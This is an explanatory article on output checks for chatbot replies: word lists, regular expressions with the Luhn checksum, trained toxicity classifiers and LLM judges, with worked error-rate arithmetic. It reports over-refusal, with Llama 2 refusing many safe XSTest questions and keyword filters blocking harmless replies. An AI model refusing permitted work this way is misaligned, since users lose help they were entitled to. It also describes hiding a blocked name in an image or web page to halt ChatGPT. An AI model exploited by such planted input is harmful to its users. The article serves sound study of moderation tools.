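# Machine-learning classifiers and LLM judges as checks on chatbot replies

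## What an output check does and how its errors are counted

A chatbot built on a large language model generates a new reply each time, and no operator can read every reply before a user does. Many operators therefore use a program called a validator to check replies before users see them. The validator returns pass or fail, sometimes with a score or corrected text. Manuals and research papers often call it a guardrail, a term that also covers checks on what the user types. A validator can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a second language model that judges the reply.

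NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, part of the manual for its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes input checks that inspect the user's message before the model receives it. If the chatbot draws on documents, further checks filter the passages it retrieves. Others steer the conversation or control the model's use of outside tools. Output checks come last, and they allow, edit or block the reply before it reaches the user. Input and output checks are the most common types, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Because an output check examines the reply itself, it can catch a rude or invented answer to a harmless question, which an input check can't do.

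A chatbot's reply can be wrong in many ways. *The Guardrails Hub*, a catalogue of ready-made validators from the software company Guardrails AI, lists 65. Some look for abuse, such as toxic language or profanity. Some look for personal data, or for secrets such as the keys that programs use to log in to each other. Others enforce an operator's limits on subject matter, such as bans on drug names, mentions of competitors, or topics outside a permitted list. One catches only negative statements about a company named Sky Electric. An operator may also forbid medical or legal advice. Several validators compare a reply with source documents and look for claims that the sources do not support. Many test only form, such as whether a text is valid JSON (a format in which programs exchange data), all lowercase, or exactly two words long.

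### Three sample replies

Whether a text is valid JSON has an exact answer, but there is often no exact answer to whether it is abusive or off topic. Three invented replies show how much these tasks differ.

The card reply comes from a shop's support chatbot: "Your refund will go to the card we have on file, 4111 1111 1111 1111, within five days." It should fail an output check almost anywhere, because a chatbot should not display a full payment-card number. The number is the only thing wrong with the reply.

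The process reply comes from a coding assistant: "To kill the stuck Python process, look up its ID and run kill -9 followed by that number. If child processes survive, kill those too." It should pass, but a validator that reacts to single words such as "kill" will flag it. Chatbots have made the same mistake by refusing safe questions. To test for such refusals, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions with vocabulary similar to that of unsafe ones, and paired many of them with unsafe counterparts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process". Meta's Llama 2, run with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes examples of safety-tuned models still refusing the Python question.

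The party reply answers a question about an election: "Polling day is Thursday. Both parties have good people, but if you care about schools, please do consider voting for the Unity Party." It contains no insult, private data or dangerous content, so a check for abuse or harm would be right to pass it. It fails only if the operator has set a rule against such replies. Rules like this are ordinary, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* page gives "not talking about politics" as its first example of what the toolkit is for. A bank or a government department would want the rule, but the Unity Party would not want it for its own campaign chatbot.

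### What can follow a failure

The plainest response is to block the reply and show a fixed message in its place. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from the manual of Amazon's service for running language models, lists this among its options, along with masking the offending content with a tag. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* has a menu of seven actions, and Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* follows one bad reply, "damn you!", through them:

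- Withholding the reply leaves the user with an empty response.
- Repair deletes the offending word and returns "you!".
- Asking again sends the model a new prompt that names the banned words, and the model writes another reply.
- A combined action repairs first, checks the result, and asks the model again only if the repaired text still fails.
- Filtering applies to structured data, where it drops the one field that failed and keeps the rest.
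- Raising an error hands the decision to the application's own code.
- Doing nothing lets "damn you!" through and records the failure in a log.

Each of these actions also produces a log entry, so an operator can first run a new validator in log-only mode to see what it would have stopped.

Repair suits some faults much better than others. In another example from Guardrails AI, a validator for personal data replaces a name and an email address with placeholders and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The card reply would still be usable after the same treatment. Deleting the party's name from the party reply would leave an appeal to vote that doesn't say for whom, so the options are to block the reply or to ask the model again, which takes the time and money of generating a second reply.

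The action can also depend on the kind of failure and the check's confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for prompts, suggests automatically blocking a high-confidence case of cyber abuse but sending an uncertain case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. In a cascade, only suspicious texts go on to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic uses this arrangement for its chatbot Claude.

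### The kinds of check

Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and a chatbot writes its reply one token at a time. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and then adjust each list, layer by layer, based on the other tokens. After a few layers, "kill" has different numbers beside "process" than beside "person", so the model can treat the two uses differently.

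A rule-based check follows fixed instructions, such as a word list or a text pattern, and learns nothing from data. It can find sixteen digits in a row almost instantly, but if "kill" is on its word list, it will always fail the reply about killing a process.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a text to a category, usually with a score. Many classifiers are encoders, which are transformers, such as BERT, that convert a whole text into numbers used to classify it rather than generate text. A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on the chatbot's activations, the numbers its network computes while generating a reply.

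Other checks use a language model that can write. A guard model has had extra training to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a built-in list of harms, which may not include electioneering. A policy-reading model has had extra training to apply whatever written policy the operator supplies at the time of the check. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model, of the same sort that powers the chatbot, prompted to give a verdict. The operator can give either of the last two the rule about politics in plain words. These categories overlap. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* separates only encoders from models acting as judges, and notes that some of the judges have had extra training too.

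### Counting the errors

Every kind of check sometimes passes harmful text and sometimes flags harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, gives an example of each error. One model passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. In the same test, a harmless remark that someone made about themselves was flagged.

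For some rules, no engineering can remove such errors. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden reply and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets that condition. Idealised rules about whether a statement is true, or about what code does when run, do not meet it, and any check on them misjudges infinitely many texts. The proof does not establish how often those texts occur, so a check may still err rarely in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend writing a rule about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

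Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies a day and the check should fail 1,000 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of those 1,000 that the check fails. At 95%, it catches 950. The miss rate is the remaining 5%, so 50 bad replies reach users. The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of the 999,000 acceptable replies that the check wrongly fails. At 1%, that is 9,990 replies a day.

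The check has failed 10,940 replies in all, so its flag rate (the share of all replies that it fails, rightly or wrongly) is about 1.1%. Precision is the share of failed replies that deserved to fail, here 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. Roughly eleven of every twelve users whose replies were blocked had made an acceptable request and would have received an acceptable reply.

| Per 1,000,000 replies, 1,000 of them bad | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
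|---|---|---|
| Bad replies caught | 950 | 950 |
| Bad replies missed | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptable replies wrongly failed | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Flag rate | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| Precision | 9% | 66% |

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

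When *p* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. In the first column, perfect detection would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a twentieth of its value would raise it to 66%. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the site's content. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. They therefore tune the model's instructions primarily to reduce false alarms, while keeping the detection rate above a set minimum.

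A base rate of one in a thousand is not unusually low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of messages on a subject, not of bad replies, but they show how rare the cases a check looks for can be. At a base rate of 0.01%, even the better check in the table would have a precision of only 16%.

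The base rate also explains why a check can do well in a published test and poorly in use. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, the check with the 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 99%. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a real example from language models that look for false citations in research papers. If 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. *HALLMARK* points out that a test set can still rank checks for use elsewhere, because detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the base rate. Precision does depend on it, so a precision figure from one setting does not apply to another with a different base rate.

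Plain accuracy is an even worse measure, and Google's guidance for developers advises against using it where one category is rare. In the example above, a program that passed every reply without checking it would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the check that catches 950 bad replies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The 0.05% false-alarm rate in the second column of the table is realistic, at least for a check with a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's newer check on live traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates differ because a flag rate includes correct flags, but when almost all traffic is harmless they are nearly equal, and the false-alarm rate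 can be no higher than the flag rate. Anthropic's check looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is much easier to define than rudeness.

### Threshold and latency

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to decide where failing begins. That cut-off is the threshold. In Google's example of a spam filter, the model gives each email a number between 0 and 1, and emails above the threshold go to the spam folder. Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies and wrongly fails more good ones, so a detection rate quoted without its false-alarm rate means very little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that guards in live products run at a small false-alarm rate, and accordingly compares detection rates at a fixed one. (Whether a score of 0.9 really means a 90% chance is a question of calibration.)

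Latency is the time a check adds before the user sees the reply. It matters most with streaming, where the chatbot shows its reply piece by piece as it writes. The operator must then either hold the text back until the check has finished or check each piece as it arrives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested the second approach by feeding harmful answers to a guard one sentence at a time. The guard interrupted 95.0% of the answers before the end and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, so users would already have seen about an eighth of it. Streaming also limits what the operator can do when a reply fails the check. Of the seven actions Guardrails AI offers, only logging and raising an error work with streaming.

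Each additional check on a reply raises the chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a running check's false-alarm risk as the chance that it goes off at any step of a safe reply. If a reply has twenty sentences and the check has a 0.05% false-alarm rate on each, with independent errors, about 1% of acceptable replies will set it off at least once, as in the first column of the table.

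Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 checking systems in *BELLS-O* and argue that buyers should weigh detection, false alarms, latency and cost together. They contrast a system that has a 95% detection rate, costs $1 per call and takes three seconds with one that has a 90% rate, costs a tenth of a cent and takes a tenth of a second. For the chatbot with a million replies a day, the first would cost $1 million a day and the second $1,000, and the first would catch 50 more bad replies.

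## ChatGPT's blocked names and checking by fixed pattern

Validators that follow fixed rules need the least computation, and users of OpenAI's ChatGPT almost certainly encountered one in late November 2024. When they asked "Who is David Mayer?", the chatbot stopped partway through its answer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced the text already on the screen.

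404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also lists Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer. Some of these blocks were old. Ars Technica's reporters had run into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, and according to *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone had brought up Faber's name four months before the thread.

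OpenAI spoke only of "one of our tools", so the mechanism is inferred, but the evidence for it is strong. The names stopped ChatGPT in any context. They had no effect in OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models, and this suggests that the check was part of the ChatGPT product, not the model. Exact wording also mattered, since ChatGPT would discuss the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild when he was called "David de Rothschild". The Wall Street Journal expresses the rule as an old-fashioned computer instruction: IF the name appears, THEN delete the text and print the error.

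### Why a company might block a name

OpenAI's motive for blocking a name is clearest in Hood's case. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case, though his lawyers said he was the person who had reported the bribes. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that the name filter may have begun there. This is consistent with Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, which recalls a reader pointing out the block on Hood's name about a month after his threat.

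Two of the others had also given OpenAI some reason to block their names. ChatGPT had invented a sexual-harassment scandal about Turley and cited a nonexistent newspaper article, though Turley said he had not sued and OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had explained publicly how to use the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to have ChatGPT's data on a person deleted. Zittrain had lectured on the "right to be forgotten", but he had never asked for a block, and he told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024) that he didn't know why his name caused the error. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he co-founded, quotes him comparing the result to Windows' "blue screen of death". Nobody had a good explanation for why Faber's name was blocked.

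Techdirt therefore objects to the "we know why" in Ars Technica's headline. The reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter dates from the Hood settlement and exists to stop ChatGPT from inventing facts about people. His explanation is convincing for Hood and plausible for Turley and Scorza. But Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list, so a legal complaint was neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked. OpenAI said only that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that it does not comment on individual cases.

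Whatever the motive, blocking a name is a crude remedy for a false statement, because the rule looks for the name and not for the falsehood. By Amer and colleagues' proof, no program can enforce a ban on untrue statements perfectly, so an operator under legal pressure may well choose a rule it can enforce. The price is that every true statement about the person goes too. OpenAI gave much this answer to a public figure who asked it to correct his date of birth. As noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* recounts, OpenAI said it could block the data only by blocking all information about him. (noyb is an Austrian privacy group, and it took up his complaint.)

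### Who else the block caught

Many people share the name David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already had trouble because of a different list of names. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias, and the historian's family told The New York Times that the coincidence had frozen his financial transactions and spoiled his travel plans. The historian died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's error.

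The block also gave strangers a way to stop the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside an image of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who had not noticed the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website's owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

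OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024, but the other five names still stopped the chatbot. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI would not explain those blocks. noyb's *AI hallucinations*, about a later complaint, contends that a block leaves the false information in the system, where the GDPR still applies to it.

In 2025 a similar measure at Meta had the opposite problem and let too much through. Meta's chatbot had falsely said that the activist Robby Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck told Fortune that Meta then "blacklisted" his name, but that it still appeared in news stories the product displayed, and users could then ask for more about him. A Meta executive apologised and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

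### Word lists, exact and fuzzy

The results of a word list depend on how the program matches words. If it searches for the letters "kill" anywhere in a reply, it will fail replies that contain "skill" or "skillet". Most lists therefore match whole words and ignore capitalization. But whole-word matching misses variants. A list that contains "vote" will pass "voting" unless someone adds that form, and a list that contains "kill" will pass "k1ll".

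Fuzzy matching deals with misspellings by allowing a small difference, usually measured by edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. "K1ll" is one edit away from "kill", but so is "will", so a fuzzy list with "kill" on it would fail a large share of ordinary English, including the reply about the refund card. Fuzzy matching is much safer for full names than for short words, because long entries are far less likely to resemble unrelated text. "Jonathan Zitrain" is one edit from the professor's real name, and nothing else in normal writing comes close. Another approach is to tidy the text before an exact comparison, for example by turning "1" into "i" and removing accents.

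### Regular expressions and the Luhn checksum

A list can't hold every possible card number. A regular expression describes the shape of a text instead, in a compact notation that nearly all programming languages support. This one finds sixteen digits in groups of four:

`\b\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}\b`

Here `\d{4}` means any four digits, and `[ -]?` allows an optional space or hyphen between groups. The `\b` at each end marks a word boundary, so the pattern skips sixteen digits that sit inside a longer unbroken run. It matches "4111 1111 1111 1111", with or without the spaces, but not an American Express number, which has fifteen digits, or a card number spelled out in words. An operator can add a pattern for each of these cases but has to anticipate them.

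The pattern also matches sixteen-digit numbers that have nothing to do with cards, such as some parcel-tracking numbers. A checksum removes most of these. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that the whole number satisfies an arithmetic test, the Luhn checksum, which Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised to catch typing mistakes. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For the short number 48272:

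| Step | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Double every second digit from the right | 4 | 16 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Subtract 9 from results above 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row adds up to 20, so 48272 is valid. Mistyping one digit to get 48372 makes the total 21, and swapping two neighbouring digits to get 42872 makes it 23, so both numbers fail. The test catches every error in a single digit and every swap of neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90.

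About one random number in ten passes the checksum, because for any opening digits only one last digit makes the total a multiple of 10. If a shop's chatbot mentions 1,000 sixteen-digit tracking numbers, the pattern alone produces 1,000 false alarms, and the pattern with the checksum produces about 100. The operator can reduce the number further by checking whether the opening digits belong to a real card issuer. Passing these checks does not establish that the card exists. The number in the refund reply passes the checksum with a total of 30, but it is a dummy number that payment companies publish for testing.

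### Format and schema tests

When a chatbot's output goes to another program, the operator can test its form exactly. A format test checks whether the text is valid JSON. A schema test also compares the output with a written description of the required fields, their types, and any permitted ranges. For a refund, the schema might require an order number, a currency from a short list, and an amount between 0 and 100. An output fails if it has no order number or gives the amount as "twenty-five".

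A refund amount of 52 passes even if the shop owes the customer 25, because the schema only describes a well-formed refund. Checking that the amount is right requires the shop's records. The test also does not combine easily with streaming, because incomplete JSON is invalid and the test has to wait for the closing bracket.

### The three sample replies

Suppose an operator checks every reply against the card pattern with the Luhn checksum and a whole-word list of violent terms that includes "kill". The card pattern correctly flags the refund reply. The word list flags the reply about the stuck Python process, which is a false alarm. Neither rule flags the reply recommending the Unity Party, which is a miss if the operator bans political advice.

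The operator could add "Unity Party" to the list. The check would then block the recommendation, but it would also block a neutral sentence naming the parties on the ballot, and it would still pass a recommendation of any other party. Listing every party would block more neutral answers and still miss a reply that praises "the party that has run the city since May" without naming it. A pattern can describe a card number, which is a particular arrangement of digits, but political recommendations are alike in meaning and can be worded in any number of ways.

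### What fixed rules do well

When the target has a fixed form, few methods do better than a rule. An ordinary processor can search a reply of a few hundred words for thousands of terms in well under a millisecond, at negligible cost. The same text gets the same verdict every time until someone edits the rule. The rule detects 100% of listed names that appear in their listed spelling.

Rules are also easy to inspect. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which compares ways of sorting a central bank's notes on its conversations with firms, describes its keyword method as completely transparent. An engineer can read a list, predict what it will do, and trace any failed reply to the entry that caused it. Deleting an entry normally affects only the replies that contain it, while retraining a classifier to fix one mistake can change its verdicts on many other texts.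 However, only people who can see the list have these advantages. Turley and Zittrain could not see it, and Turley complained to The New York Times about the company's lack of transparency.

### Keyword lists against trained models

Several studies have run keyword lists and trained models on the same texts. In the one closest to an output check, *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) looked for an automatic way to tell whether a chatbot had refused or fulfilled an unsafe request. They collected sixteen replies from various models to each of 440 unsafe requests and labelled all 7,040 by hand. Half of the replies were to versions of the requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or put into code. They used 2,640 of the labelled replies to train models and kept the other 4,400 for testing.

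Xie and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *a* is the share of replies on which the check and the people agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

About 70% of the replies were refusals, so a program that labeled every reply a refusal would match the human labels about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

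| Method | Kappa (× 100) | Time for one pass over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 37.3 | about 0 seconds |
| BERT, trained on the labels | 74.6 | about 4 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the labels | 81.0 | about 11 seconds |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.9 | about 260 seconds |

If each method used the two labels in the same proportions as the human labellers did, the keyword list would agree with them on about 73% of replies and the trained Mistral model on about 92%. The list looks for stock phrases of refusal, which mislead. Under the labelling rules, a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives the instructions counts as going along with the request, and one that opens with "Sure, here is my response" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

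The comparison somewhat favours the trained models, because they learned from replies to the same 440 requests, labelled by the same six people, while the list came from earlier research. Ready-made safety models did less well. Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to label unsafe text in general, scored 39.0, hardly better than the list, and two others scored 52.5 and 60.6. Much of the trained models' lead seems to come from training on this exact question. Still, BERT needed only 2,640 examples and four seconds to double the list's score.

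A keyword list can also outperform a language model. In the central-bank study, researchers asked whether paragraphs were about wages or about labour, and took the majority view of several human readers as correct. The keyword dictionary had a better F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the detection rate) than a language-model classifier, which was more precise but missed more of the relevant paragraphs. Even a single human reader, measured against the majority, missed 9% of them. The dictionary's result is not very surprising, since a paragraph about wages will usually contain "wages", "pay" or "salary", but few subjects that worry chatbot operators have such a dependable vocabulary.

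Government records are a harder case for fixed patterns. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) concerns documents that US agencies may withhold because they record internal advice given before a decision. Classifiers trained on examples consistently outperformed hand-picked lists of keywords. One reviewer picked keywords before labelling any documents, and the researchers then trained a classifier on that reviewer's labels. Only one of the reviewer's keywords, "option", was among the words the classifier relied on most. The reviewer could evidently recognise the right documents without being able to say in advance which words would identify them.

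People also disagree about what belongs on a keyword list. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) counts full control over the terms as an advantage of such lists, but cites research showing that two people, or even one person at different times, tend to write very different lists for the same subject. An operator's list will probably miss terms that a second author would have included.

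An operator can use a list together with a classifier, but one study of AI training data suggests that the list may add little. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a model. Of their methods, the list of dangerous names took the least compute, but adding it to a trained classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained those names.

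EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* put the list first instead, to save computation. It searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological risks. Around 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed at once, and only the rest went to a trained classifier. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model. The same order could work for chatbot replies as long as the unwanted ones nearly always contain a listed term, because the classifier never examines a reply that the list has passed.

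## Guardrails AI's toxic-language validators and the small trained classifier

Abuse, like political persuasion, has no fixed form. "You are a terrible person" contains no word that an operator would normally ban, and many words that belong on a list of insults also appear in harmless sentences. The usual alternative to a word list is a classifier trained on many thousands of examples to recognise sentences that people find abusive. Guardrails AI's catalogue offers a word list, two classifiers and an LLM judge for much the same purpose.

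### Four validators for one job

Guardrails AI's *Ban List* (2024) is the simplest. The operator supplies the banned words, and by default the validator fails any text containing a string within one edit of any of them. In the manual's example, it catches the codename "athena" written as "A T H E N A". The five added spaces would count as five edits, so the search evidently ignores spaces.

Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* (2024) runs a classifier on the operator's computer. It gives each text seven scores between 0 and 1, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexually explicit content. Guardrails AI's *Bert Toxic Language Validator* (2024) does a similar job with a BERT model. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language LLM* (2026) keeps the seven categories but sends the text to a general-purpose model, by default Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. The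 operator needs an access key and pays for each check, and the reply leaves the operator's computer.

| Validator | How it examines the text | When the text fails | Unit checked by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban List | Fuzzy search for the operator's words | A string is at most one edit from a listed word | Whole text |
| Toxic Language | Local classifier | Any of seven scores is above 0.5 | Sentence |
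| Bert Toxic Language Validator | Local BERT classifier | The score is above 0.5 | Sentence |
| Toxic Language LLM | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Any of seven scores is 0.5 or more | Sentence |

The three thresholds of 0.5 are not equivalent. A classifier calculates its score from the text by a fixed formula, while Claude is presumably prompted to write a number as its score. Even for one classifier, the right threshold has to be found by experiment. Guardrails AI found that 0.5 worked best in its own tests, but its older guide, *toxic_language*, gives a default of 0.25.

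That guide also gives an example of the repair action. In a three-sentence reply, the first and last sentences describe a language model, and the middle one is "I am shocked by how disgusting and vile you are." The validator deletes the middle sentence and returns the other two. In the alternative "full" mode, it scores the whole text at once and returns nothing if the text fails.

Checking by sentence keeps more of the reply, but the classifier then scores each sentence without the ones around it. The reply about the stuck Python process ends with "If child processes survive, kill those too", which doesn't mention Python or a computer. If that sentence fails, the repair leaves the user with half the instructions and no sign that anything is missing. The classifier can also miss a threat that spans two sentences, such as "I know which school your daughter goes to. She finishes at three",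 because each sentence would pass alone.

Operators also have to choose what happens to a flagged reply. By default, both Toxic Language and its LLM version do nothing, so an operator who keeps the standard settings will log abusive replies but still show them to users.

### From a sentence to a score

The local classifiers are encoders, so they split the text into tokens and turn each token into a list of numbers (768 in the standard size of BERT). An encoder receives the whole text at once and adjusts each token's list using the tokens on both sides. A chatbot's model can use only the earlier tokens, because it has not generated the later ones yet.

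Next, the program reduces these lists to a single list, or vector, called *h*. It can average them, or it can take the list belonging to a special token that it placed at the start of the text. For each label the classifier has a vector of weights *w*, as long as *h*, and one further number *b*. It multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching weight, adds up the results and adds *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

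The total *z* can be any number. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The text fails if *p* is above the threshold. A *z* of 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5.

For example, imagine an encoder that uses three numbers per token instead of 768. For the text "You idiot", its last layer outputs (0.4, −0.6, 1.0) for "You" and (1.2, −0.4, 1.4) for "idiot". The average of the two lists is *h* = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2).

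| Label | Weights | *b* | *z* | Score *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Threat | −1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −2.7 | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the text fails the check for insults but passes the check for threats. At 0.8, it would pass both. The scores do not have to add up to 1, because each label has its own sigmoid and a sentence can be both an insult and a threat.

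### Learning from labelled comments

A training program sets the weights. It runs the classifier on texts that people have labelled and measures how far each score is from the human answer. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is −ln *p* if the label applies and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. For "You idiot", the score of 0.71 gives a loss of 0.34 if people called it an insult and 1.24 if they did not. The program then changes all the weights slightly, including those inside the encoder, to lower the loss, and moves on to the next texts. The encoder has already learned a good deal about language from unlabelled text, so a few thousand labelled examples can be enough, as they were for Xie and colleagues' BERT.

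Toxic Language uses a classifier from Detoxify, an open-source library that Laura Hanu and colleagues at the content-moderation company Unitary published in 2020. According to Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the library contains three models, each trained on data from one of three public competitions that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw ran from 2018 to 2020. The first is a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia. The second uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and was trained on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The third covers seven languages. Guardrails AI's older guide names the RoBERTa model, while its current description names the Wikipedia model but lists the RoBERTa model's seven labels.

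Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. A Detoxify score therefore estimates how such raters would react to a comment on a website. It has little to do with danger, so polite instructions for poisoning someone could easily pass. The refund reply with the full card number and the reply recommending the Unity Party would probably pass too, since neither is rude.

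On the first competition's test, the Wikipedia model reached an average AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.989 for the winner, which combined several models. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen acceptable one. It measures only how well the classifier ranks texts, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still make many errors at a particular threshold.

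Other products use the same RoBERTa model. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, a rival validator, runs it with the same threshold of 0.5, so an operator who installed both products for safety would mostly get the same errors from each.

### Perspective and its closure

Perspective, Jigsaw's own toxicity classifier, predates Detoxify and has been a free online service since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces its history through 241 research papers. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day and responded in about a tenth of a second. The New York Times used it on readers' comments. AI developers used it to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. An error in Perspective could therefore shape a model and go unnoticed in the model's test results.

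Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. Anyone who has downloaded a Detoxify model can keep running it after Perspective closes.

Perspective's users also had no control over changes to the model. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a public list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. An operator who runs a downloaded classifier gets the same scores for the same text until they install a new one.

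The scores were also easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled them against a collection of texts in which half were toxic. If only one text in 1,000 were toxic, a score that meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection would mean a chance of less than 1%.

### Identity words and unfamiliar text

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by Detoxify's makers, describes a user's report that "I am a woman who is deaf" received a high score and "I am a man" a low one. People often mention minorities online to attack them, so words such as "gay" appear in a large share of the abusive training examples, and the classifier learns to treat those words as evidence of abuse. A chatbot for a disability charity would use such words often, so a classifier with this bias could flag many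 of its harmless replies.

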